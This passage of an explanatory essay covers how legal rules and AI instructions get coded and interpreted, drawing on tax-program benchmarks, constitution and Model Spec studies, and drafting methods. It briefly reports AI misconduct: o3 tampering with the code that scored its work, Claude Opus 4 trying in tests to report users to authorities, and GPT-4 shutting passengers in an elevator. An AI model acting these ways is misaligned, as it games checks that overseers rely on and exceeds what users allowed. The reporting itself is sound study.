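| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

GPT-6 did far better by writing a program than by working out each return itself, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because the columns of scores may cover somewhat different returns. Han and colleagues report 51 test returns, but the scores for the 2025 programs are all multiples of 2.5 points, which fits 40 returns, and the scores in the first column are multiples of 2, which fits 50.

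A small share of wrong cells can make a large share of returns wrong. Fable 5.1's one-pass program got 94% of cells right but only 55% of returns. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 miscoded the line that calculates the refund, so its program failed for everyone who was owed one.

Debugging did not always help either. GPT-6's one-pass program for 2024 got all 51 returns right, while the debugged version got 44. The researchers do not explain the drop, but a change that satisfies a handful of sample returns can easily break a case they don't cover. The 2024 samples tested nearly 95% of the cells but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a program takes for different facts. Even the accountants' returns tested only 73% of the branches, so a perfect score leaves about a quarter of them untested.

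The task was also easier than coding a statute. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because officials have already turned the law into concrete steps for ordinary taxpayers. If the officials misread the statute, a program that follows the form exactly will repeat their mistake, as Washington's prison software did.

### Programs that run and are wrong

Most of the remaining mistakes gave no warning. Han and colleagues picked 50 cells at random from Opus 5.5's code and used another AI tool to compare each one with a trusted version. The tool proved that 43 pairs would always give the same result. For the other seven, it found facts on which the two versions gave different results, and in six of these the mistake was in Opus 5.5's code.

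One of the six was in a Virginia form that gives an extra exemption to people aged 65 or over. The program looked up the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the data file used "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. It found no date and treated the spouse as under 65, so a couple with a spouse born in 1956 would lose an exemption without seeing an error message.

In the seventh case, the trusted version was wrong. It gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. A comparison like this is useful even when the model's code is good, because it shows a person exactly where to look.

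The code for the state tax deduction contains a simplification that no test seems to have caught. The limit depends on "modified" adjusted gross income, but the code uses adjusted gross income, with a comment that the two are roughly the same. They are equal for most people but can differ for someone who excludes foreign earnings. A human programmer might have made the same choice, and a reviewer would notice it only by reading the comment.

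Models do worse when they start from the legal text itself. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models the text of rules and the facts of a case, and asked them to write a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The cases covered federal tax, state housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. On the hardest tax calculations, the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 44% of the time.

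That figure describes 2025 models on cases the researchers had selected for difficulty, so it is a poor guide to current accuracy. The types of mistake are more informative, and they varied by subject. In the housing cases that three leading models failed on every attempt, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax cases, the models often chose the right rule but entered the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Most errors in the baggage-fee cases were arithmetic.

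Many of the faulty programs still ran and produced an answer. Writing Prolog did make some failures visible, because a program that would not run gave no answer, whereas models that answered directly more often gave a wrong one. A crash is better for a benefit office than a wrong answer, because somebody has to deal with the crash.

The researchers classified errors by comparing the models' programs with reference programs, most of which a language model had also written. They kept a reference program if it ran and its final answer matched the known one. A program can pass that check for the wrong reasons, especially on a yes-or-no question, so some references may misstate the law.

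Larger models seem to be better at this work. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy rose sharply with model size when models had to translate both the statute and the case without human help. It suggests that better models could eventually encode whole legal systems. Someone would still need to check which reading of the law the models had encoded.

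### Whether coding agents ask

A coder who finds a gap in an instruction can ask about it or guess. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents ask or guess. Coding agents are language models that can run commands and edit files as well as write text.

The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. One task was about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but didn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague answered if the question concerned one of those details.

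Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details, but only 39% when it had to decide for itself whether to ask for missing ones. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. GPT-5.4 asked about only around a quarter of the gaps and filled the rest with assumptions.

These results overstate the harm guessing does in everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that models could often solve without asking. In ordinary requests, the obvious guess is often right. But the programmers in the bankruptcy experiment also guessed, filling gaps in an outline without telling the law student.

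In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and explicitly told them to clarify the request before writing any code. The 100 tasks came from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Another language model played the client and answered the coding models' questions using a complete list of requirements. The table shows how often two of the coding models produced software that passed every test.

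| What the coding model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request only | 6% | 5% |
| The first request and a conversation with the client | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the models still did not find out everything they needed. The strongest of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered working software for 67 of the 100 jobs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also found that interaction helped, improving results on vague requests by up to 74%.

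The two larger studies differ on when to ask questions. Li and colleagues examined real freelance conversations and found that 69% of the requirements missing from the first request had emerged by the end of the first quarter of the conversation. But when Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the task description without the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Some questions occur to a coder only after the work has begun. The successful lawyer and programmer in the bankruptcy experiment likewise kept going back to the law as they coded.

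The simulated client in these studies always had an answer, but a legal coder usually cannot ask the legislature what it meant, and the legislature may never have considered the point.

### Disagreement among model readers

When a model follows a written rule directly, nobody has to turn the rule into code, but the model still has to interpret it. Anthropic's original method, *constitutional AI*, used models this way in two stages. In the first, a model criticised its own answers against a principle drawn at random from a list called a constitution and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model chose the better of two answers under a random principle, and further training rewarded the kind of answer it preferred. If the judging model takes "harm" to include hurt feelings in one case and only physical injury in the next, the training will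 reward conflicting behaviour.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much model readers disagree. The Princeton-led team adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and took real chatbot conversations. It asked several interpreters whether each response complied with a rule, and calculated the *entropy* of their answers:

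entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of interpreters who give a particular answer, and the sum covers all the answers given. If twelve interpreters all agree, the entropy is 0. If one dissents, it is 0.41, and if they split evenly between yes and no, it is 1.

When five different models interpreted the 56 rules, 20 of the rules produced at least one dissent in more than half of the conversations. Two rules did so in more than 85% of conversations, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

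Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic had used its principles to choose between two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements that a single response must meet. A bread recipe, for example, indicates neither a desire to benefit humanity nor a lack of one. A judge comparing two recipes can call them tied, but a judge assessing one recipe has to decide whether it breaks the rule by not indicating that desire.

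The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they left the rule unchanged and told all the models how to read it. They wrote twelve interpretive strategies based on principles judges use, including a narrow one that resembles textualism and a broad one that resembles purposivism. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy. Most strategies reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

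Without further guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly, though not every rule. In one reported case, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When told of a lockdown because of a deadly virus, it shut two passengers in the elevator for their own safety.

### Rewriting rules until the readers agree

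The second remedy was to change the rule. The researchers gave a small model three conversations on which interpreters had disagreed, and it wrote ten new versions of the rule. A larger model then judged a set of conversations under each version, using each of the twelve strategies, and the version with the lowest entropy went into the next round. They also trained a model to do the rewriting, with a penalty for straying far from the original wording. The table shows three of the five rules they revised and the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

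| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265, 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345, 0.096 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337, 0.016 |

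The first two revisions replace a duty to act with a duty to refrain. This settles the case of the bread recipe, which neither opposes nor promotes torture. Because most conversations have nothing to do with torture, this change could account for much of the improvement. It also weakens the rule, since a history essay that describes slavery without comment would satisfy the new version and arguably break the old one.

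Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning, and most of them saw no substantial shift in the versions in the table. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule expresses what its author wanted. Interpreters, like human coders, can all agree on a wrong reading.

The third revision shows the problem most clearly, because it is hard to see what makes it more precise. The interpreters agreed almost perfectly on it, but the entropy does not indicate whether they judged ordinary answers compliant or noncompliant.

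That rule closely resembles one in Anthropic's early constitution, which favoured responses "less risky for humanity in the long run". In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried, in tests, to report users to the authorities for "egregiously immoral" behaviour. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, suggests that the constitution's rule may explain this. If a user is faking the results of a clinical trial, emailing the drug regulator might well make humanity safer in the long run.

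The research paper is more cautious and says that a causal link is hard to draw. Claude could have picked up the behaviour elsewhere, for example from the many texts in which employees who expose fraud are the heroes. The example does show that the rule's wording permits such a reading. This may be because the rule dates from a time when Claude mostly wrote replies to people. Its writers had less reason then to weigh a user's privacy against the good that a model might do by sending emails. Hart's toy car exposed the same kind of gap in the park rule. The revised version of Claude's rule would not close the gap, since a duty to "prioritize actions" that reduce risk gives a model more reason to report someone.

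### Searching for contradictions in the Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, by finding requests on which models behave differently. They paired values such as "task adherence" and "business optimization" and had language models write requests that put the two in conflict. In one request, a user wants a board-meeting paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

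Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each of the two values and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. If four models' answers score 5 and a fifth's scores 1, the standard deviation is 1.6, just above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000 of the requests.

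Next they asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests that had divided the OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. They found requests where this seems true, such as questions about a risky subject that may come from a legitimate researcher. Answering can break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

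Still, on about 95% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one answer passed, so most disagreement did not expose a contradiction. In some cases the Model Spec left a choice open. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, and the judges passed them all. Zhang and colleagues call this a lack of detail. Rule writers may also leave such choices open on purpose.

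The judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec meant, with each pair reaching the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. The disagreement shows that OpenAI needs to decide whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, which the text could easily specify.

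### Fiduciary duty as an instruction

Adding detail to instructions cannot cover every case. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay, a legal informatics researcher at Stanford, proposed giving AI systems some of their goals as legal standards instead. His main example is fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or financial adviser to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest.

Suppose a retired person tells an AI system to get the highest possible return on their savings this year. Taken literally, the command favours an enormous gamble. A fiduciary would ask how much the client can afford to lose. Nay argues that nobody can write down every such condition in advance, but that courts have spent centuries deciding what loyalty requires in particular situations. A model that has learned from those decisions can apply the standard to a case its user did not foresee.

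In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay tested models on thousands of questions built from American court opinions. A model from 2020 got 27% right, which was worse than guessing, while OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78%. The scores are now of historical interest, as early evidence that general progress in language models also improved their grasp of legal standards.

One objection is that a model could recognise a breach of duty in a court opinion without being loyal, just as a dishonest trustee may understand the duty perfectly. Another is that legal standards work partly because of the institutions around them. He and colleagues point out that the value of a broad standard depends on what protects people when it is misinterpreted. A client can sue a disloyal adviser, and the judgment then guides other advisers, but a model that misreads its duty in a private conversation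 may never be corrected.

It is also unclear whom the model should serve. A chatbot has a user, a company that built a product on it and a developer that trained it, and their interests can conflict. The law has detailed rules for human fiduciaries with such conflicts, but someone would have to decide which rules apply to the model. A standard also cannot replace a formula where a program has to calculate an amount. The proposal suits open-ended work for one person much better than it suits tax or benefits.

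### How Anthropic and OpenAI now want instructions read

Both companies have since moved somewhat closer to Nay's position, though neither has made its models legal fiduciaries. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, which had been mainly a list of principles, with a long explanation of its aims. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions in the new version, including one on helping people make biological weapons, but otherwise prefers judgment to fixed rules.

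Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to goals and standards that people leave unstated. Someone who asks for a shorter email, for example, presumably still wants it to include the meeting time. If a company that uses Claude gives it ambiguous or conflicting instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. Where the constitution itself is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the reasons given in it and Anthropic's broader intentions. This is an interpretive strategy of the kind He and colleagues tested, and it is purposivist.

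OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend. An instruction is normally the best evidence of their intent, so a model should usually follow it, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The company removed much of its detailed advice on style because it expects more capable models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case.

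The rules that He and colleagues tested date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues tested the 2025 Model Spec, so neither study measures how consistently models read the new texts. Their results still suggest what to check. A model that relies on judgment should avoid some absurdly literal answers, but two models, or two versions of one model, also have more room to differ. The reasons Anthropic gives for its rules could reduce that difference, much as a statute's stated purpose can help a judge.

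### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

A model can go wrong because it misinterprets an instruction, or because it interprets the instruction correctly and still does something else. Li and colleagues designed their experiment to tell these failures apart. After each conversation with the client, they started two runs from the same point. In one, the model wrote the software, and in the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted.

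The models sometimes misunderstood requirements that the client had fully explained. Between 3% and 6% of their answers about these requirements were wrong, depending on the model. For 6% to 8% of the 512 requirements, a model explained the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the test for it. The most likely reason is lack of skill, since the client's wishes gave the model no reason to resist. The question may also have drawn the model's attention to a detail it had overlooked while coding.

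A third pattern looks more like evasion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work instead of doing the task. When the testers asked o3 afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no. That answer makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, though it does not prove that the model considered the user's intention while it was working. Apple's presentation about buttons similarly made a misunderstanding unlikely when the company later allowed only plain text.

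Better wording can help with the first failure, because a definition of "quick" or a worked example about omitted facts gives the model information it lacked. It does little for a model that knows what the user wants but lacks the skill to build it. That model needs more ability or more testing. Wording alone also cannot stop a model that has learned in training to get a high score by any available means. Anthropic's constitution addresses this problem by warning Claude against convincing itself that a safeguard does not apply, and by saying it is better to report that a task cannot be done as specified. But a model that disregards its user's evident wishes may disregard that passage too, so the remedy has to come from training and from checks that the model cannot alter.

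Clear wording still helps somewhat against evasion, because it makes a breach easier to prove. A judge could hold Apple to the word "buttons" without any argument about the spirit of the order. Similarly, a simple program can detect when an agent breaks a rule against editing the test files, but checking whether it followed a rule to "solve the task honestly" requires another interpreter.

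## Drafting instructions that will be coded

An author can answer many of a coder's questions in advance. Suppose a city council resolves that "pensioners get $300 a year towards heating, less a tenth of their savings income and halved if they share a heating system, unless they live in a care home". A programmer would have to make up several rules to code this, though most readers would think they understood it. The table lists what the council could add, with earlier cases in which similar omissions or doubts caused trouble.

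| What to state | Possible wording | Earlier trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | "Pensioner" means anyone aged 66 or over on 1 December. | Two bankruptcy teams borrowed "undue hardship" from disability law. |
| The unit | The city pays one grant per household. | Medicaid software decided per household instead of per person. |
| Order of calculation | Subtract the tenth of savings income, then halve. (With $500 of savings income, this gives $125. The reverse order gives $100.) | Washington's prisons took a percentage of too large a number. |
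| Rounding | Round only the final amount, down to a whole dollar. | US tax law does not specify how to round to whole cents. |
| Missing data | If savings income is unknown, pay the full grant and check later. | A tax program found no date of birth and denied an exemption. |
| Precedence of exceptions | The care-home exception overrides every other rule. | Two overlapping exceptions can stop a Catala program. |
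| Purpose | The grant exists to keep older people warm in their own homes. | A park rule gives no hint about war memorials. |
| Worked examples | A couple with $500 of savings income and shared heating gets $125. If an example conflicts with a rule, the rule prevails. | Federal officials published the example of Maria and John after the software had failed. |

Drafters need to state the legal force of examples because examples can be wrong. The official report on Washington's prisons printed an example with an arithmetic mistake. Under Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974, the rest of the Act prevails if it conflicts with the schedule of examples. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act lets examples extend the provision they illustrate. A coder can work with either approach. If the law has neither, a program that follows the rule may fail a test based on the example, and nobody will know whether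 to correct the program or the test.

### Allen's diagrams

Even a text with all these parts can have unclear logic. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, blamed much litigation on unintended ambiguities and proposed that drafters find them by laying out each provision almost as a diagram.

Layman Allen's method uses six logical relations: "and", "not", "if", "if and only if", an "or" that allows both alternatives, and an "or" that allows only one. The drafter breaks a provision into its smallest statements, arranges them as conditions and results, and chooses the relation between them. The drafter then writes the conditions as a numbered list above a line and the result below it. Allen called this "systematically-pulverized" form.

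One of Allen's examples is a section of the Uniform Sales Act, a model American statute, on when a seller may cancel a sale. It has three conditions:

1. The seller has not delivered the goods.
2. The buyer has repudiated the contract, shown an inability to perform it or seriously breached it.
3. The seller gives the buyer notice.

A seller who meets all three conditions may cancel. The section leaves open whether a seller who skips one of them, such as the notice, could still cancel on some other ground. Each condition might or might not rule out other grounds, so there are 2³ = 8 readings. Courts resolve such doubts both ways. Allen thought the best reading was that none of the conditions ruled out other grounds, partly because another section of the Act gave sellers one.

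A coder can turn "if" into "only if" without noticing. The most natural program is "if the seller gave notice, allow cancellation; otherwise, refuse it", and "otherwise" rules out cancellation without notice. "Unless" is ambiguous in the same way. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, describe Allen's later analysis of a patent statute, in which "y unless x" could mean only that y is true when x is false, or also that y is false when x is true.

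Allen would still have let legislatures be ambiguous. A legislature that could agree only on an unclear "or" could keep it in lower case, while a capital "OR" or "&OR" would show that it had deliberately chosen between the inclusive and exclusive meanings. That would have helped coders who have to guess whether an ambiguity is an oversight or a compromise.

The evidence for the method is thin but favourable. *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method* (Allen and Engholm, 1978) reports a test in which students answered questions about tax provisions roughly 20% faster and 30% more accurately with the rewritten versions. *The Status of Normalized Drafting* (Ziegler, 1989) found only one formal empirical study, also by Allen and Engholm. It used a New York statute on plain language, and accuracy rose by up to 80% but speed did not change. The method's advocates ran both tests. The tests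 measured how well people answered questions, so they do not show that coders would write better programs.

Ma and Wilson object that Allen's approach treats drafting as a problem of grammar. They argue that unclear grammar is often accidental, whereas drafters often choose unclear words deliberately, and a diagram can't settle what "reasonable" means. They think symbolic logic may be more useful for checking a draft than for writing one.

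### Numbered steps and sentence templates

British tax statutes apply a simpler version of the same idea. Section 23 of the Income Tax Act 2007 sets out the income tax calculation in seven steps. The taxpayer adds up income, deducts reliefs, deducts personal allowances, applies the tax rates, adds the results together, subtracts any tax reductions and adds certain charges. The Act calls the result of the first step "total income" and the result of the second "net income", so other provisions can refer to an exact point in the calculation.

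The position of a step can affect how much each taxpayer saves. An allowance of £1,000 at step 3 saves £400 for someone who pays tax at 40% and £200 for someone who pays at 20%. A tax reduction of £200 at step 6 saves each of them £200. A coder can also write and test each step separately, as the AI models did with the cells of American tax forms.

Engineers have conventions for wording single sentences. In 1997 Scott Bradner wrote RFC 2119, which defines words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY for use in internet standards. MUST means an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an exception for a good reason, if the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY means optional. A later document added that the words have these meanings only in capitals. A similar convention might have helped the three coders who disagreed about whether "regard shall be had" in the Australian Copyright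 Act created an obligation.

*EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a 2009 paper by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, sets out five sentence templates. Four begin with a keyword that shows when the requirement applies. The fifth, for requirements that always apply, has no keyword. The table pairs shortened versions of the paper's engine examples with prison rules in the same form.

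| Template | Engine example | Prison example |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword: always applies | The system shall prevent engine overspeed. | The program shall limit total good time to one third of the base sentence. |
| When: an event | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the system shall switch it on. | When a prisoner arrives from jail, the program shall start the enhancement at day zero. |
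| While: a state | While the aircraft is in flight, the system shall keep fuel flow above a minimum. | While a prisoner is serving the enhancement, the program shall award no good time. |
| If, then: something unwanted | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the system shall use an estimate. | If the jail has not certified its good time, then the program shall alert the records office. |
| Where: an optional feature | Where the system has overspeed protection, it shall test it before departure. | Where a sentence includes an enhancement, the program shall show its end date separately. |

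"If, then" has its own template because, in the engineers' experience, early requirements often omit what should happen when something goes wrong. Legal drafters tend to forget this too. The opinion in *King*, for example, did not cover a prisoner whose jail days and good time exceeded the base sentence.

Mavin and colleagues rewrote part of an airworthiness regulation with the templates. The 36 original requirements became 47, and their average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The whole text shrank by only about 9%, because much of the drop in average length came from splitting long sentences. The engineers counted eight kinds of fault. Five disappeared, and ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common.

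The engineers adjusted the templates to fit this same text and also did the scoring. They caution that judging vagueness is subjective. Their team included a certification expert, so part of the improvement may have come from asking the expert what the regulation meant.

Some of the rewritten requirements also differ in meaning from the originals. One original sentence covered changes of control mode that result from a fault. The new version is tidier, but it covers every change of mode and so imposes a wider duty. When a model rewrote AI rules to reduce disagreement, their meaning shifted in a similar way.

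### Clauses inside clauses

Coders have to understand a text before they can program it, and psychologists have measured which features of legal writing get in the way. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, found that contracts contain far more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitals and *centre-embedded* clauses than ordinary English. A centre-embedded clause interrupts another one, as in this invented rule:

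"Good time that a prisoner whom a county jail has held before trial has earned shall reduce the base sentence."

The reader has to remember "good time" through two interruptions before learning what happens to it. The same rule is easier to follow as two sentences: "A county jail may hold a prisoner before trial. If the prisoner earns good time there, the department shall subtract it from the base sentence."

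In an experiment with 108 people, excerpts with these features were harder to recall and understand, even for experienced readers, and centre-embedding harmed recall more than any other feature. In two later experiments, whose abstract appears in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, lawyers also understood and remembered simplified contracts better, and rated them just as enforceable.

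*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) tested two explanations for why lawyers write legalese even if they prefer plainer texts. One was that drafters keep inserting new conditions into old sentences. The other was that people use legalese to make a text sound like law, much as they make a magic spell rhyme.

The researchers asked 200 Americans to write laws against crimes and stories about people committing them. Participants got all the details at once for half of the texts, but for the other half they wrote a draft and then had to add more details. The laws contained more centre-embedding than the stories, but revising a draft made no clear difference. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote laws and also, in the role of a tour guide, descriptions of laws for foreign visitors. The laws were again more convoluted, although both kinds of text had the same content.

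The participants were not legislators, and they revised each text at most once, whereas a statute may go through dozens of amendments. The experiments therefore do not rule out editing as a cause of convoluted statutes. *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, from the contract-drafting site Adams Drafting, rejects the account, as its title indicates. The tour-guide result is more useful to a drafter because it suggests that people can state the same rule more simply if they imagine a visitor reading it.

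None of these experiments asked anyone to write a program. Splitting sentences can also mislead coders, because an exception in its own sentence may seem to apply to everything before it. Some programmers in the bankruptcy experiment made this mistake with an "unless" that applied to only one paragraph.

### The Washington instruction, rewritten

Washington's prison software subtracted the good time a prisoner had earned in jail but not the days spent there, so it allowed too much further good time. A better work request to the programmers could have read as follows.

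*Purpose.* Give prisoners credit for the days and good time from jail, without letting anyone's total good time exceed the legal limit.

*Scope.* One prisoner with one base sentence and one enhancement. Refer all other cases to the contact below.

B is the base sentence, J is the time spent in jail and G is the good time the jail has certified, all in days. The rate r is 15% for serious violent offences and one third for others.

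*Steps.*

1. Limit = r × B, rounded down.
2. If G is above the limit, reduce it to the limit.
3. Remainder = B − J − G. If this is negative, count the surplus jail days towards the enhancement and set the remainder to zero.
4. Prison good time is at most r × remainder, rounded down, or the limit minus G, whichever is smaller.
5. Apart from any surplus under step 3, the enhancement runs in full from the day the prisoner arrives, with no good time.
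6. If J or G is missing, give no release date and alert the records office.

For example, if B = 1,490, J = 138, G = 69 and r = one third, the limit is 496 and the remainder is 1,283. Prison good time is at most 427, so the total is at most 496.

*Conflicts.* If the steps, the example and the tests disagree, stop and ask.

*Contact.* The name and telephone number of a lawyer who has read the opinion.

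The request also needs three test cases. The table gives the maximum total good time, in days, for the example and each test. The first row gives the correct values, and the others show what four faulty programs would return.

| Program | Example: B 1,490, J 138, G 69 | Test 1: B 1,200, J 300, G 60 | Test 2, at 15%: B 2,000, J 200, G 40 | Test 3: B 180, J 150, G 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps | 496 | 340 | 300 | 60 |
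| The department's formula | **542** | **440** | **334** | **104** |
| A flat share of B, as under the old policy | 496 | **400** | 300 | 60 |
| Limits the good time from jail but not the total | 496 | 340 | **304** | 60 |
| Limits the total but lets the remainder go negative | 496 | 340 | 300 | **54** |

The worked example would have caught the department's actual error. It would have missed the other three programs, because its jail awarded one day of good time for every two served, and at that rate the methods give the same result. Test 1 has a jail that awarded much less, as King's did. Test 2 has the limit take effect, and Test 3 has a base sentence shorter than the credit from jail. Each of the other three programs fails only one test, so omitting any test would leave one of them undetected.

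The rate also needs to be stated exactly. The statute's limit is one third, but the Washington State Department of Corrections described it as 33 percent. Over 1,490 days, the difference is five days. The rounding probably also explains why Ronda Larson, the department's legal adviser, put Curtis Robinson's maximum at 60 days, when a third of his 183-day sentence is 61.

In 2015, the Court of Appeals of Washington considered how to round a prisoner's good time. The prisoner claimed 666 days for 1,331 days in jail. Half of 1,331 is 665.5, and the court approved rounding down to 665 because rounding up would have exceeded one third of the total.

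The programmer can ask the contact questions that the text does not answer. Step 3 follows the rule that Larson devised for Robinson, and a programmer should not have to invent that rule. The programmer might also have asked whether the footnote in *King* let the department keep counting jail days towards the enhancement.

If the person who writes the request misreads the ruling, the formula, example and tests may all repeat the mistake, as the records office's hand calculations did. A second lawyer should therefore work out the expected results from the opinion without seeing the formula. Even without a second lawyer, the stated limit gives some protection, since anyone can see that 542 is more than 496. The stabbing victim's father found the error in roughly this way.

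According to the news site MyNorthwest, investigators recommended an outside monitor, a new way of ranking software repairs and a duty to tell senior managers about errors that affect release dates. Those changes could have shortened the three-year delay after 2012, but they would have done little about the previous ten years, when nobody knew the software needed repair.

### Drafting with coders in the room

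Some governments involve programmers while a law can still change. According to *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018), the Dutch tax administration began a project called POWER in 1990 to manage the whole process from writing legal texts to implementing them.

New Zealand tried a more intensive version in early 2018 under the name Better Rules. Policy officials, legislative drafters, service designers and programmers spent three weeks reworking parts of two existing laws, one on local property tax rebates and the other on holiday pay. They agreed on the concepts first, then drew the decisions as diagrams, and wrote both the English rules and the code from those diagrams. A programmer who finds a gap at this stage can ask the person writing the law, whereas the coders in most of the earlier cases had only a finished text.

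In 2018, all the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed on seven principles for "digital-ready" legislation, and since July of that year ministries have had to assess new bills against them. The principles call for simple rules, objective criteria that a computer can apply, where suitable, and the same concepts across different laws. If each ministry defines "income" differently, for example, a program can't reuse another agency's figure.

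Germany has required a similar *Digitalcheck* since January 2023. Federal ministries consider early on how officials will carry out a law digitally, and the guidance encourages them to draw the process. The independent National Regulatory Control Council then examines how the ministries carried out the check.

None of these programmes was set up to measure how many coding errors it prevents. New Zealand's trial covered two laws and had no second team drafting them in the usual way. Denmark and Germany apply their checks to new legislation generally, so they have no comparable group of unchecked laws. The case for joint drafting therefore rests mainly on evidence from elsewhere, such as the successful bankruptcy team, whose law student and programmer kept questioning each other. A ministry could collect better evidence cheaply by giving two versions of a draft to separate coders and comparing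 their programs on the same test cases.

### Exact hours for lorry drivers

Clear numbers do not guarantee sensible results. A 2006 European regulation limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive. Drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and daily and weekly limits also apply. A recorder called a tachograph logs the vehicle's movements, and software checks the log for violations.

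*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (Joosten and Montoya García, 2024) describes a driver who moves for one minute, stops for two and moves for another, 135 times in a row. The driver has spent nine hours in the cab without a proper break. But the two-minute stops do not count as driving, so the total is 135 × 2 = 270 minutes, or exactly four and a half hours, which is legal. The regulation exists to keep exhausted drivers off the road, and its drafters probably never imagined this case.

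The regulation defines a week as running from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday, and lets drivers extend their daily driving from nine hours to ten twice a week. It does not specify which week a ten-hour shift belongs to if it begins on Sunday evening and ends on Monday. Joosten and Montoya García report that different tachograph readers assign such shifts to different weeks "and hence they implement different laws". Some programs use whichever week gives the smaller fine.

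If a weekly rest runs from one week into the next, it can count towards only one of them. Jespersen and colleagues consider a driver who rests from Sunday noon until the following Saturday. If this rest counts for the first week, the driver can be fined for not resting in the second, despite having had nearly six days off. A new rest that starts the next day can count for the second week, but that leaves the third week without one. The driver can continue like this for a year, after which the records of the first week may no longer exist.

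Another provision requires drivers to compensate for a shortened rest "before the end of the third week following". This sets a latest date but no earliest one, so a literal reading would let drivers count extra rest they took three years before.

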